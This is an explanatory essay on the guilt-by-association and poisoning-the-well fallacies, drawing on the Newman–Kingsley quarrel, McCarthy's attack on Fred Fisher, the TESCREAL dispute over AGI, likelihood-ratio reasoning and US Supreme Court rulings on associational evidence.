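# Guilt by association and poisoning the well: when an attack on the speaker's connections or trustworthiness is a fallacy

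## What do the two terms mean, and how did Newman's quarrel with Kingsley produce one of them?

Guilt by association and poisoning the well both turn an audience against a speaker without answering what the speaker says. Writers on logic usually treat them as relatives of the *ad hominem*, a reply to an argument that attacks the person who gives it. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, shows that an ad hominem can be fallacious or reasonable, using the example of a mother who tells her son not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy. The son answers that she smokes herself. If he concludes that her argument is worthless, he is mistaken, because the evidence that smoking is unhealthy doesn't depend on who cites it. If he only doubts whether she believes her own advice, he has a fair point, though she can reply that nicotine is addictive and that this is another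 reason not to start.

Guilt by association discredits a person or claim because of a link to a disliked person or group. For example, a councillor proposes later closing hours for pubs, and an opponent answers that the landlord who lost his licence for serving children wants the same thing. Excelsior OWL's *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, part of an online college writing guide, notes that such a charge can be factually accurate. When it is, any fault lies in what the critic infers from it.

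Poisoning the well means discrediting a speaker in advance so that the audience will distrust whatever the speaker says. Fallacy Files' *Poisoning the Well* gives the example of a debater who warns the audience that his opponent is a dentist, and will of course oppose fluoride in the water supply because it would cost him business. The warning makes anything the dentist then says about fluoride sound like an attempt to protect his income.

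Authors classify the two moves differently. According to Macagno (2013), in *Strategies of Character Attack*, Walton puts both under the circumstantial ad hominem, which turns on a conflict between someone's argument and their conduct, earlier positions or company. Poisoning the well is then the version with the strongest conclusion, that nothing the person says deserves consideration. Fallacy Files' *Guilt by Association* instead classes that move as a red herring, which the site's *Red Herring* equates with drawing an irrelevant conclusion. A logic textbook from AU Press lists poisoning the well among "fallacies of emotional bias", and Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyses it as a tactic for silencing an opponent. The choice of category matters little, except that putting guilt by association under irrelevance suggests that a person's associations never bear on the question,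 when sometimes they do.

### Argument and testimony

Whether an attack on the speaker is fair depends largely on whether the speaker is arguing or testifying. An argument offers reasons that the listener can check, while testimony is a statement that the listener can accept only on the speaker's word. The mother is arguing when she points to the medical evidence, so her honesty hardly matters. But when she says she saw her son's friend buying cigarettes on Tuesday, she is testifying, and a habit of lying would matter a great deal. Walton makes the same point about courts, where a lawyer may properly attack a witness's credibility. He dislikes the textbook label "abusive" for direct personal attacks because it implies that they are all fallacious.

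Walton sets out the direct attack as an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of argument whose conclusion holds only until someone raises a good objection. The premise is that the speaker is a person of bad character. The conclusion is that the audience should not accept the speaker's argument. Three critical questions go with it:

1. How well does the evidence support the charge against the speaker's character?
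2. Is character relevant in the kind of discussion where the argument came up?
3. Does the critic conclude that the audience should reject the claim outright, whatever else supports it, or only that the speaker's word should carry less weight?

An attacker who cannot answer one of these loses the argument by default. All three come up in Newman's quarrel with Kingsley, which gave poisoning the well its name.

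### The quarrel of 1864

Charles Kingsley was an Anglican clergyman and a popular novelist. John Henry Newman had been one of the Church of England's most admired preachers before he became a Roman Catholic in 1845. In the January 1864 issue of *Macmillan's Magazine*, Kingsley wrote that "Truth, for its own sake, had never been a virtue with the Roman clergy." He added that Newman taught that it need not be one and on the whole ought not to be, and that Heaven had given the saints cunning as a weapon against the brute force of the world. Kingsley later reprinted the passage in *What, Then, Does Dr. Newman Mean?* and said that he had written it "deliberately and advisedly".

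Newman complained to the publishers of a "grave and gratuitous slander". Kingsley replied to him directly and named his source, a sermon called "Wisdom and Innocence" that Newman had published in 1844. But Newman was still an Anglican at the time and, as he pointed out, the sermon contained no such claim.

Wilfrid Ward's biography of Newman prints Kingsley's first draft of the apology in the chapter *The Writing of the 'Apologia'*. In that draft, Kingsley wrote that "No man knows the use of words better than Dr. Newman" and said he was pleased that truth had Newman for an ally "in this, or any other matter". Newman objected to both phrases and Kingsley cut them. In the three-sentence version published in the February issue, Kingsley wrote that Newman had denied in the strongest terms the meaning Kingsley had put on his words, and expressed "hearty regret at having so seriously mistaken him".

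This concession did not answer Newman, who had asked Kingsley to identify the words that supported the charge, not to read them more kindly. On 12 February Newman published the correspondence with a satirical digest. In it, Kingsley offers to take Newman's word that he never taught lying, and Newman is struck dumb, having thought it was "my word that happened to be on trial". The joke raises a real difficulty. If Newman did teach that priests may lie, his denial gave little reason to believe him, but if the denial was good enough to accept, Kingsley should have stopped hinting at the charge.

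The Spectator took up the affair on 20 February and found Newman's original letter too humble, because it asked indirectly for reparation that he should have demanded openly. Its editor, Richard Holt Hutton, admired Kingsley and was not a Catholic. He had read the sermon and still judged, as Ward reports, that "the whole justice of the matter" lay with Newman, though he thought the punishment heavier than the offence. Kingsley answered with the pamphlet. While writing it, he told a correspondent that he had "a score of more than twenty years to pay".

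### From Liguori to "every word"

In most of the pamphlet, Kingsley accuses Newman of credulity, with long passages on relics and miraculous oil. He had withdrawn the charge of conscious dishonesty, and he considered himself bound by his apology to treat Newman as an honest man up to 1 February 1864. He considered himself free to attack anything Newman had printed since then, and he did so in the last pages.

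Kingsley started from a real flaw in Newman's pamphlet. Its title page gave the question as whether Newman taught "that truth is no virtue", which drops the words "for its own sake" from Kingsley's accusation and makes it sound cruder than it was. Kingsley called the omission an "economy", a term from Newman's own theology for giving hearers only as much of a truth as they can take in. He then brought up Alfonso da Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian saint whose moral theology guided Catholic confessors. Kingsley wrote that one must suppose Newman had become a convert to Liguori's views since 1 February, but he quoted no statement by Newman to that effect.

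Kingsley did quote two handbooks, by Scavini and Neyraguet, that condensed Liguori's teaching. He believed the Catholic colleges at Oscott and Maynooth used them, or had until recently. By his account, the handbooks allowed a speaker to use words with a double meaning, even on oath, and let the hearer take them in the wrong sense, because then "we do not deceive our neighbour, but allow him to deceive himself". For example, a witness whom a judge questioned unlawfully could swear that he knew nothing of the crime, meaning that he knew of no crime the judge could lawfully ask about.

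Kingsley then applied the doctrine to Newman's denial that he had ever said the thing, let alone meant it. He asked how anyone could tell that Newman's denial didn't mean "I did not say it: but I did mean it". He also suggested that Newman might have known the accusation was true and thought himself entitled to deny it, since a heretic had no right to make it. Kingsley therefore declared himself "in doubt and fear" about "every word Dr. Newman may write".

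The guilt by association comes in the middle of this chain, where Kingsley treats Newman's membership of a clergy that studies Liguori as evidence that Newman followed him. The poisoning comes at the end, where "may write" refers to Newman's future writing and "every word" allows no exceptions, so a reader who accepted Kingsley's argument would discount Newman's defence before reading it.

Newman described the same steps in *Apologia Pro Vita Sua*, the first weekly part of which appeared on 21 April 1864. He wrote that Kingsley had attributed to him the knavery of "a whole priesthood", so that he found himself "whirled away in the gulph of notorious quibblers, and hypocrites, and rogues". But he reserved his strongest language for the attempt "to poison by anticipation the public mind against me", which he called "poisoning the wells".

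Fallacy Files credits Newman with the first use of the phrase in this sense, and traces the image to the medieval libel that Jews had caused the plague by poisoning town wells. (*Early Accusations of Well Poisoning against Jews*, a historical study, finds little reliable evidence of such accusations before the fourteenth century.) An older version of Wikipedia's article *Poisoning the well* traces the phrase to warfare, where defenders fouled the water ahead of an invading army. Newman's text fits the warfare account better. Just before using the phrase, he writes that he is at war with Kingsley, that "war has its laws", and that there are things a fair fighter will not do. Some Victorian readers may have associated the phrase with the libel, but the passage does not allude to it.

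Newman complained that the better he defended himself, the less anyone would believe him. If he was natural, Kingsley would tell readers that true art hides itself. If he was convincing, Kingsley would say he was an able logician. If he showed warmth, Kingsley would say he was acting the injured innocent, and if he kept calm, that he was a smooth hypocrite. "The more triumphant are my statements," Newman wrote, "the more certain will be my defeat." He compared himself to a sane man locked up by mistake in an asylum, who pleads his case to visitors and hears one remark how naturally he talks, almost as if he were in his senses.

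Reasoning of that kind breaks an elementary rule of evidence. If warmth makes guilt more likely, its absence must make guilt at least slightly less likely, so the two cannot both count against the same man. Kingsley had not written any of this, however; Newman was predicting what he would say. Kingsley had written to ask how he could tell a truthful denial from an equivocal one, and the doubt behind that question is at least coherent. An honest man and a skilled equivocator might produce the same defence, which would then not be evidence either way. Newman's defence would still have been futile, but readers would be ignoring his words, not counting them as fresh proof of guilt.

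### Was the suspicion reasonable?

Kingsley had better grounds for questioning Newman's honesty than the phrase "poisoning the wells" suggests. Anyone could check what the sermon said, as Hutton did, but the dispute was also about what Newman had meant, and on that he was the main witness. The February apology rested only on his denial. His opinions about when he could use words in a double sense were therefore directly relevant to whether that denial should be believed. They mattered even more for the *Apologia*, a history of his private convictions, because readers had to take much of it on trust.

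So character was relevant, but the evidence for the charge was poor. Kingsley's best evidence was a note to one of Newman's university sermons, where Newman wrote, admitting that he was exaggerating, that "in certain cases, a lie is the nearest approach to truth". The note shows that Newman was interested in the limits of plain speaking, but not that he would excuse false oaths. Kingsley himself wrote "I hope not" about whether Newman shared the casuists' view of truth, trusting that an English gentleman and Oxford scholar would know better. Since Kingsley still hoped that Newman rejected the doctrine, he had little basis for using it to doubt every word Newman might write.

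Part of Newman's answer did not depend on his own credibility, because readers could check it. In his note *Lying and Equivocation*, in the later editions of the *Apologia*, he explains that Rome had found nothing in Liguori's works "worthy of censure", a technical verdict that did not approve any particular opinion of his. When the Archbishop of Besançon enquired, the authorities replied that priests could also follow other approved authors. This breaks the link Kingsley needed between priests and Liguori's views, since a priest could be in good standing and think Liguori wrong about equivocation.

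In the original 1864 version of *Lying and Equivocation*, Newman also objects, correctly, that Kingsley left out Liguori's condition that equivocation requires a "just cause". The point helps Newman less than he thought, because Liguori's definition of a just cause, which Newman quotes in Latin, covers any honourable end that preserves goods useful to spirit or body. Newman read this as confined to rare or special cases, but a suspicious Protestant could answer that protecting one's good name, or the Church's, sounded like an honourable end.

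As to how far he went along with Liguori himself, the later *Lying and Equivocation* is candid, and it does not give Newman the simple view of truth that Kingsley demanded. He goes through four ways of misleading people:

- Silence he accepts without difficulty.
- Evasion he calls "perfectly allowable", while warning that the cleverer a man is, the more likely he is to overstep. His example is St Athanasius, who turned his boat round to meet the soldiers hunting him on the Nile and had his men tell them that Athanasius was close by.
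- Equivocation, the play on double meanings that Kingsley had accused him of, he rejects as firmly as "the rest of my countrymen", siding with stricter Catholic theologians such as Gerdil and Natalis Alexander.
- An outright untruth he can imagine telling in an extreme case, for instance to protect the secrets of the confessional.

Newman says he could imagine thinking it allowable to lie, "but never to equivocate". So Kingsley was wrong about the particular doctrine, but he was right that Newman left more room for misleading people than a plain-spoken Englishman might like. Newman pointed out that the great Anglican divines also left such room and defended untruths told for a just cause. To explain how anyone could trust priests who used such textbooks, he argued that a theologian writes lenient rules for other people's consciences but holds himself to a stricter standard.

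That last answer is also testimony, so a reader who believed Kingsley's warning could dismiss it too. Newman seems to have understood this. Ward prints a letter of 23 April in which Newman asks an old Oxford friend, R. W. Church, to check his account of the years before his conversion and to find any letters that would show his state of mind at the time. Those letters would date from the 1840s, so they could not have been written to answer a pamphlet of 1864.

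Kingsley does worst on Walton's third question. His evidence was a shortened quotation and the fact that Newman belonged to a clergy some of whose manuals allowed equivocation. That would have justified asking Newman where he stood, and perhaps reading one or two of his denials with extra care, but it came nowhere near justifying distrust of everything he might publish.

Newman used the method himself. In the pages where he protests at poisoned wells, he also describes Kingsley as narrow-minded and "stone-blind to his ignorance", and Ward thinks he meant to win belief for his own side by exposing the inferiority of Kingsley's mind. He left those pages, including the phrase he had coined, out of the 1865 reprint of *Apologia Pro Vita Sua*. The introduction to a later edition objects that the book vindicates Newman but doesn't answer Kingsley's general argument against Rome. This objection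 has some merit, because Newman had cleared himself partly by distancing himself from Liguori, which did less for the priests who followed Liguori.

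## How does guilt by association work, and where does the inference fail?

Kingsley reasoned from the textbooks of the Catholic clergy to the character of one priest, and from his character to the worth of anything he might write. Verheij (2002), in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, quotes a general form of this reasoning from Walton's 1998 book on the ad hominem, and points out that it is really two inferences joined end to end. The critic infers that someone is a bad person from their link to a group that deserves moral condemnation, and then infers that nobody should accept the bad person's argument. With the milder conclusion that Walton thinks usually fits an ad hominem better, the whole chain runs:

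1. Person *a* is linked to group *G*.
2. *G* deserves condemnation.
3. So *a* is of bad character.
4. So *a*'s argument deserves less weight.

Doubts about each line of the argument add up. A critic who is 80 per cent sure of each line, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four hold.

### Attacking a person through a group

Guilt by association requires a real link that runs in the right direction. Walton discusses Rocco DiSpirito, a New York chef who backed a boycott of Canadian seafood in protest at the seal hunt, on the grounds that most of the seal clubbers were also snow crabbers. Walton reads this as putting the crabbers in the same category as the sealers, and calls the argument "at least questionable". One problem is that it relies on the share of sealers who catch crab, when the relevant figure is the share of crabbers who hunt seals. Suppose there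 are 1,000 sealers, of whom 900 also catch crab, and 9,000 crabbers in all. Then 90% of sealers are crabbers, but only 10% of crabbers are sealers. A better argument available to DiSpirito is that a boycott would cost the sealers money. That argument doesn't require the crabbers to be guilty of anything, though it does require a justification for the financial losses to innocent crabbers.

Condemning a group is easy to justify when its purpose is wicked, as with a gang that exists to rob people, but much harder when the critic has looked only at the group's worst members. If three people bring a racist banner to a march of ten thousand, the banner is evidence about those three, and perhaps about the stewards who let them stay. Excelsior OWL notes that guilt by association often occurs together with hasty generalisation. The generalisation is usually the step from a few members to the whole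 group.

Even a group that deserves condemnation may have current or former members who don't share its fault. They may have joined for another reason, not known what the leaders were doing, or left when they found out. Inferring bad character from membership therefore requires evidence that the fault is common among members or that this particular member shares it.

A speaker's character is a sound reason to doubt their argument only when they are asking for trust. A former gang member who gives a friend an alibi is asking for trust, but if he points out that the police report has the wrong date, anyone can check the report without trusting him.

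### McCarthy and Fred Fisher

In the best-known American example, the inference fails at nearly every step, although the association was real. In the spring of 1954 a Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on a quarrel between the US Army and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who had made his name by hunting for Communists in government. On 9 June the Army's lawyer, Joseph Welch, from a Boston firm, was cross-examining McCarthy's aide Roy Cohn and urging him to give the authorities the names of any Communists or spies he knew of.

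McCarthy interrupted. According to a newspaper report of 11 June in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, he said he was tired of these "phony requests". He said Welch's own firm had "a young man named Fisher" who had for years belonged to an organisation identified long ago as "the legal bulwark of the Communist Party". He meant the National Lawyers Guild. Fred Fisher was not in the room to answer, as a senator recalled in the Congressional Record (2014). Cohn had made a deal with Welch to leave Fisher out of it, according to East Carolina University's account of the hearings. The ABA Journal describes Cohn seeming to mouth "No! No!" as McCarthy spoke.

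Welch acknowledged Fisher's membership. When McCarthy called for a news story to prove it, Welch answered, "I will tell you that he belonged to it" (American Rhetoric, *McCarthy-Welch Exchange*). He then explained that Fisher had joined at law school and stayed for some months afterwards, which was much less involvement than McCarthy's wording suggested.

The case against the Guild was disputed. The House Un-American Activities Committee had called it the Communist Party's legal bulwark in a 1950 report, but its members included many New Deal liberals as well as Communists. The Justice Department tried to put it on the official list of subversive organisations and gave up in 1958. McCarthy offered no evidence about Fisher's character beyond his membership, and Fisher had since become active in the Young Republicans.

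The last step is the oddest, because Fisher had made no argument. McCarthy's target was Welch, so he also had to link Fisher to Welch, which he did by claiming that Welch had recommended Fisher as counsel for the committee. Senator Karl Mundt, who was chairing the hearing, replied that he did not remember any such recommendation. Even if Welch had made one, it would have had no bearing on whether Cohn had passed on the names of subversives.

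McCarthy's outburst also contains a more respectable argument. He complained that Welch wanted Communists out of government "before sundown" and yet had tried to bring in a man with a "Communist front record". This is a charge of hypocrisy, like the son's reply to his smoking mother, and if it were true it would cast some doubt on Welch's sincerity. But it fails on the facts. By Welch's account, he had asked his assistants at the outset whether anything in their past could cause trouble. When Fisher mentioned the Guild, Welch sent him back to Boston because he expected someone to use the membership on national television. So Fisher had already lost a job over the association before McCarthy spoke, even though Welch thought he had done nothing wrong.

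Welch's reply, famous for the question "Have you no sense of decency, sir, at long last?", does little to explain why the membership proved nothing. It is itself an attack on McCarthy's character, though one with better evidence than most, since the audience had just watched McCarthy do what Welch was condemning. McCarthy's standing probably declined gradually. East Carolina University's account quotes a description of his reputation "slowly crumbling away" over weeks of hearings, although the United States Senate's history says his popularity evaporated "overnight". The Senate censured him that December.

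### Attacking a claim through the people who held it

The other form of the argument is that a bad person believed *P*, so *P* is false, or at least suspect. The speaker's character plays no part in it. Fallacy Files gives examples such as "Hitler was a vegetarian. Therefore, vegetarianism is wrong." It also describes how some anti-communists in the 1960s attacked the civil rights movement by pointing out that the American Communist Party supported it. The party did support the movement, but people had reasons independent of Marxism for wanting Black Americans to be able to vote, and the party's support did not weaken those reasons.

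The philosopher Leo Strauss gave this form its mock-Latin name, the *reductio ad Hitlerum*, a play on *reductio ad absurdum*, the refutation of a view by showing that it leads to something absurd or contradictory. The name appears in his *Natural Right and History* (1953), in a chapter on the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber held that reason cannot settle conflicts between ultimate values. Strauss thought this led to nihilism, because any preference, however evil, would then be as legitimate as any other when judged by reason. He wrote that following Weber's thought to its end would lead to a point "darkened by the shadow of Hitler". He then warned against a fallacy that he said had been common for decades, that of treating a view as refuted because Hitler happened to share it.

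His reason is that Hitler's belief in a view has no bearing on whether it is true. Researchers in Nazi Germany, for example, were among the first to link smoking with lung cancer, and they were right. Strauss could mention Hitler without committing the fallacy because his case against Weber was meant to rest on what follows from Weber's position. If Weber's theory leaves nobody able to say that Hitler's values were worse than Socrates', that is a serious objection whether or not Hitler had ever heard of Weber. A reader may still suspect that mentioning Hitler makes the case more persuasive than the argument alone would.

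The two kinds of argument are easy to confuse. In 2004 some members of Congress applauded when President Bush noted that parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, would soon expire. The columnist James Taranto imagined Osama bin Laden applauding too. Fallacy Files treats this as guilt by association, because the critics in Congress objected to the law on civil liberties grounds and bin Laden presumably did not. One of the site's readers defended Taranto, suggesting that he may only have meant that letting the law lapse would make terrorism easier. That would be a better argument, but it would need evidence that the expiring provisions had hindered terrorists, which the imagined applause does not provide.

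*Rational Interaction and the Pragmatics of the Slippery Slope* (Schaden, 2017), a linguist's study of how such moves work on an audience, adds that the comparison is relevant only if the shared opinion has some link to what made the other person a "bogeyman", Schaden's term for the worst person. Even a bogeyman holds countless ordinary opinions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Hitler's vegetarianism is irrelevant because his diet played no part in his crimes, but a belief that some races have no right to live is clearly relevant. Relevance still doesn't make the argument sound. It only means that the comparison points towards a real objection, which in the case of the racial belief the critic could state without mentioning Hitler.

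Guilt by association is a weak argument, but according to Schaden it works by threatening people with exclusion. A critic who wants to persuade the opponent tries to shame them into dropping the opinion, while a critic speaking to a wider audience tries to stop that audience from considering the opponent's arguments at all. Both tactics depend on the opinion looking rare, because a widely held opinion is hard to stigmatise.

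Schaden expects the move to backfire when the opinion is common. A listener who holds it knows that she is not a monster and knows many decent people who agree with her, so she can see that the argument is bad. She also assumes that speakers use their best argument, so she concludes that the rest of the critic's case must be worse and dismisses all of it. She may also take the comparison as a refusal to discuss the subject, which ends the conversation. Schaden therefore thinks the move is better at rallying the critic's own side than at winning anyone over.

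He offers this as a model of rational listeners and does not test it on real ones. Its weak point is the assumption that speakers use their best arguments. People often make a comparison with Hitler because it is quick or because they are angry, and a listener who knows this has no reason to dismiss the rest of their case.

### Tindale's test

Neither form is always fallacious, so the critic needs a way to tell a fair use from a fallacious one. In *An Introduction to the Study of Fallaciousness*, Tindale requires the critic to give reasons for believing that the association exists and that a transfer of guilt is relevant.

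He applies them to a letter that a reader sent to *Scientific American* in January 2002 about *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, in which Bjørn Lomborg disputed many of the environmental movement's claims. The letter-writer recalled two bestsellers of the 1970s, one about aliens who helped build the pyramids and the other about the Bermuda Triangle. He had once seen a television interviewer corner one of the authors, who admitted, still smiling, that he probably wouldn't have sold many books if he had put things the way the interviewer did. The letter-writer thought there was no need to look further than that remark in Lomborg's case. He added that Cambridge University Press had tarnished its reputation by publishing Lomborg's book.

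The comparison with the bestsellers fails both demands, because the letter gives no reason to think that Lomborg's book resembles them. The complaint about Cambridge meets both, because Cambridge did publish the book, and an academic press chooses its books and vouches for them to some degree. But as Tindale says, the letter never established that the book was bad, so "there is nothing to transfer". Establishing the guilt is in effect a third demand, and the one critics most easily forget, because they usually feel sure of the guilt already. The magazine's January 2002 issue carried detailed criticism of Lomborg by four scientists. The letter-writer could have met the third demand by taking up their points, and could then fairly have asked what Cambridge's reviewers had been doing.

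### The TESCREAL dispute

Real disputes are seldom as simple as that letter. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper on the motives behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements whose interests include enhancing the human body, doing good efficiently and safeguarding the distant future. The paper argues that much of the drive to build AGI comes from these movements, and that their values are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century effort to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. It also argues that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people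 building AGI.

To a critic this looks like a textbook case, because it links AGI to transhumanists and transhumanists to eugenicists, whom readers already condemn. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already attacked the idea of the bundle in 2023, when the acronym was new, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it overlooked the left-wing side of these movements. In terms of the chain above, they were objecting that the group is too mixed for the fault of some members to count against the rest. Its members do disagree, even about AI, which some effective altruists want to slow down and some transhumanists want as soon as possible.

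The defence is that Gebru and Torres are tracing the history of ideas, and so have to name the people who held them. Whether this succeeds depends on which of their claims is being defended.

Some of the claims are historical, and the evidence for them is strong for transhumanism but weaker for effective altruism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Effective altruism developed around 2010 among people trying to work out which charities did the most good, and it draws more on Peter Singer's arguments about famine relief than on Huxley.

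The claim about present attitudes needs evidence about people now, not about ancestry. There is some evidence of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading figure in transhumanism and longtermism, apologised in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996. The email is evidence about Bostrom and about what people could say on that list at the time, but it is little evidence about an engineer who joined an AI company last year. If Gebru and Torres can show that people in these movements still rank human beings by intelligence and value them accordingly, the comparison meets Schaden's condition, because ranking people in that way was a large part of what was wrong with eugenics. An effective altruist who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities is likely to react as Schaden's listener does, and stop reading, when she reads that she belongs to a eugenic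 bundle.

Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether anyone should build AGI. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything. This argument does bear directly on the question, and whether or not it is right, it would be just as strong if eugenics had never existed.

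The history does have one legitimate use here. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in the field treat AGI as an obvious goal. If part of the answer is that these people adopted the goal from an earlier movement without examining it, they have a reason to examine it now, though they might still decide that it is a good one.

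## When are a person's associations real evidence?

Textbooks that call the ad hominem a fallacy often allow exceptions. In *Logical Self-Defense*, Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair accept attacks on the person in three cases: when someone appeals to an expert, when someone is a candidate for a position of public trust, and when a statement rests on one person's word. In each case somebody is asking for trust, so their connections can matter. For example, it matters whether an expert on a drug's safety works for the company that makes it.

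David Hitchcock, who reports the three cases in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, points out that none of them involves answering an argument by attacking the person who gave it. A voter who rejects a corrupt candidate, for instance, is judging the candidate, not the candidate's arguments. Hitchcock thinks there is no ad hominem fallacy at all, so he sees no need to list more exceptions to it.

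### Hitchcock's case against the fallacy

Hitchcock starts from the philosopher Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is fairly common in real arguments and tends to deceive people. On this definition, a move that is sometimes legitimate is not a fallacy, and neither is an insult that isn't part of any reasoning. He adds that for centuries "ad hominem" meant arguing from what an opponent already accepts, and that logic textbooks began to use it for a fallacy of personal attack only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

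He then goes through real examples and finds that each is either fair or not an argument. A conference version, *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), includes an exchange from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Trudeau said a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, answered that it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau replied that it wouldn't have to stop if Hees went along "and breathed into the tank". Hitchcock considers this a joke about Hees's drinking that let Trudeau avoid admitting his mistake. Trudeau inferred nothing about the plane from the joke, so he made no error of reasoning.

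Other attacks do involve reasoning, but Hitchcock thinks it is usually sound. When Brigitte Bardot campaigned against the Canadian seal hunt in 2006, an executive of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. According to press reports, Bardot had made an appeal without offering arguments, and the media were covering it mainly because she was famous. Hitchcock therefore thinks it was fair to ask whether she was a good spokesperson for compassion. He also defends the reader who wrote in the next day to hint that the executive was protecting his industry's profits.

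Hitchcock's last example is less convincing. In 2005 a Canadian government scientist, Howard Barker, told an audience that almost all criticisms of climate predictions were "backed by people with much to lose". When someone asked what to conclude from this, Barker said the critics were "not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later emailed him to suggest that such remarks are usually a warning to examine the opponent's argument carefully, and Barker agreed enthusiastically. But Hitchcock supplied that reading, and people who heard only Barker's first answer could easily have taken it as a reason to ignore the critics.

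Hitchcock is right that many personal attacks are reasonable and that many others are only rude. He is less convincing when he says that real speakers don't make the crude mistake of rejecting a particular argument because of a fault in the person. The man who wrote to *Scientific American* about Lomborg came close to doing this when he saw no need to look further than another author's remark. Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake, and thinks a critic's bias can give a reader reason to be cautious but cannot prove the critic wrong. How cautious the reader should be varies from case to case.

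### How much does a membership show?

An association is evidence of a fault if people with the fault are more likely to have the association than people without it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely they are. It is the probability that a person with the fault has the association, divided by the probability that a person without the fault has it.

Suppose that 5% of defence witnesses would lie for the defendant, and that 80% of those who would lie belong to a certain club, compared with 8% of those who would not. Membership is then 10 times as common among witnesses who would lie, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Among 1,000 witnesses, 50 would lie, and 40 of these are members. Of the other 950, 76 are members. That makes 116 members, of whom 40 would lie, so a juror who learns that a witness belongs to the club should raise their estimate of the chance that the witness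 would lie from 5% to about 34%.

Now suppose that 40% of those who would lie belong to the club, and 32% of those who would not. The ratio of the two rates is only 1.25. The club then has 20 members who would lie and 304 who wouldn't, so learning that someone is a member raises the chance that they would lie from 5% to about 6%.

Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the same results. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, which become 10 to 19 in the first case and 1.25 to 19 in the second.

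Even in the first case, about two in three members would tell the truth. A juror who hears that 80% of the liars are members may conclude that 80% of the members are liars, which is the same mistake as in the example of the sealers and crabbers.

How much people dislike a group doesn't affect the ratio. Even for an unpleasant group, the ratio is close to 1 if people without the fault in question join nearly as often as people with it. Critics rarely have exact figures, but they can ask how common the association is among people without the fault. For example, the National Lawyers Guild also had New Deal liberals as members, which made Fred Fisher's membership weaker evidence of communism.

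### After someone has checked the argument

A speaker's associations help a listener guess whether an argument is good. If the listener can check the argument directly, the guess loses most of its value.

For example, a brewery's lobbyist argues that a new beer tax will raise less money than the minister expects. Before checking the argument, a reader might put the chance of a serious flaw at 40%, against 10% if the same argument came from an independent economist. The reader then checks the sales figures and the arithmetic and finds nothing wrong. If this check catches 95% of serious flaws and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a serious flaw falls to about 3% for the lobbyist's argument and about 0.5% for the economist's, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to less than three.

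The result depends on how good the check is. If it catches only half of the flaws, the lobbyist's argument still has a 25% chance of being flawed after passing, and the economist's about 5%. A reader who can't follow the calculations or can't get the sales figures is right to keep considering who made the argument.

Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, describes two situations of this kind. In the first, the argument is long and technical, and the reader has to trust that the jargon isn't hiding a gap. In the second, the speaker may have left something out. For example, young people carrying book bags on a college campus are probably students, but not if they are also wearing visitor badges. A listener who hears only about the bags is relying on the speaker to mention any badges. In both situations, part of what looks like an argument is testimony that the steps are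 valid or that nothing is missing.

### Three rulings of the US Supreme Court

Courts have to decide when a jury may hear about someone's associations. American federal courts treat evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which in effect means any likelihood ratio other than 1. A judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

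*United States v. Abel* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court case, arose from John Abel's trial for robbing a savings and loan in California. Kurt Ehle, who had pleaded guilty to the same robbery, testified that Abel took part. Robert Mills, a friend of both men from prison, testified for the defence that Ehle had told him of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecutor then asked Mills whether he and Abel belonged to a secret prison organisation whose members had to deny that it existed and lie for each other. Mills denied knowing of any such organisation, so the prosecutor recalled Ehle, who said that he, Mills and Abel were all members, sworn to "lie, cheat, steal [and] kill" to protect each other.

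An appeals court threw out Abel's conviction, reasoning that membership alone "has no probative value", meaning that it doesn't make a conclusion more or less likely. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the type of organisation matters. If Mills and Abel had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club, the jury would probably have inferred nothing. But belonging to a gang sworn to perjury gave Mills a strong motive to lie for Abel in particular, whether or not he accepted everything the gang stood for.

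To limit prejudice, the trial judge forbade the prosecutor to use the gang's name, the Aryan Brotherhood, and stopped a question about how it punished disloyal members. A more serious worry is that the jury heard about the gang from Ehle, the man whose honesty Mills had just attacked. Mills's denial couldn't help the jury much either, because a loyal member and a man who had never heard of the gang would both have denied it. The jury had to decide whether to believe Ehle before his evidence could count against Mills.

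The same gang's name came up in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992). David Dawson had escaped from a Delaware prison and murdered Madeline Kisner in her home. At the hearing on whether he should be executed, the prosecution showed that he had "Aryan Brotherhood" tattooed on his hand. It also read the jury an agreed statement that the name referred to a white racist prison gang that began in California in the 1960s, and that separate gangs using the name existed in many state prisons, including Delaware's. The jury recommended the death penalty.

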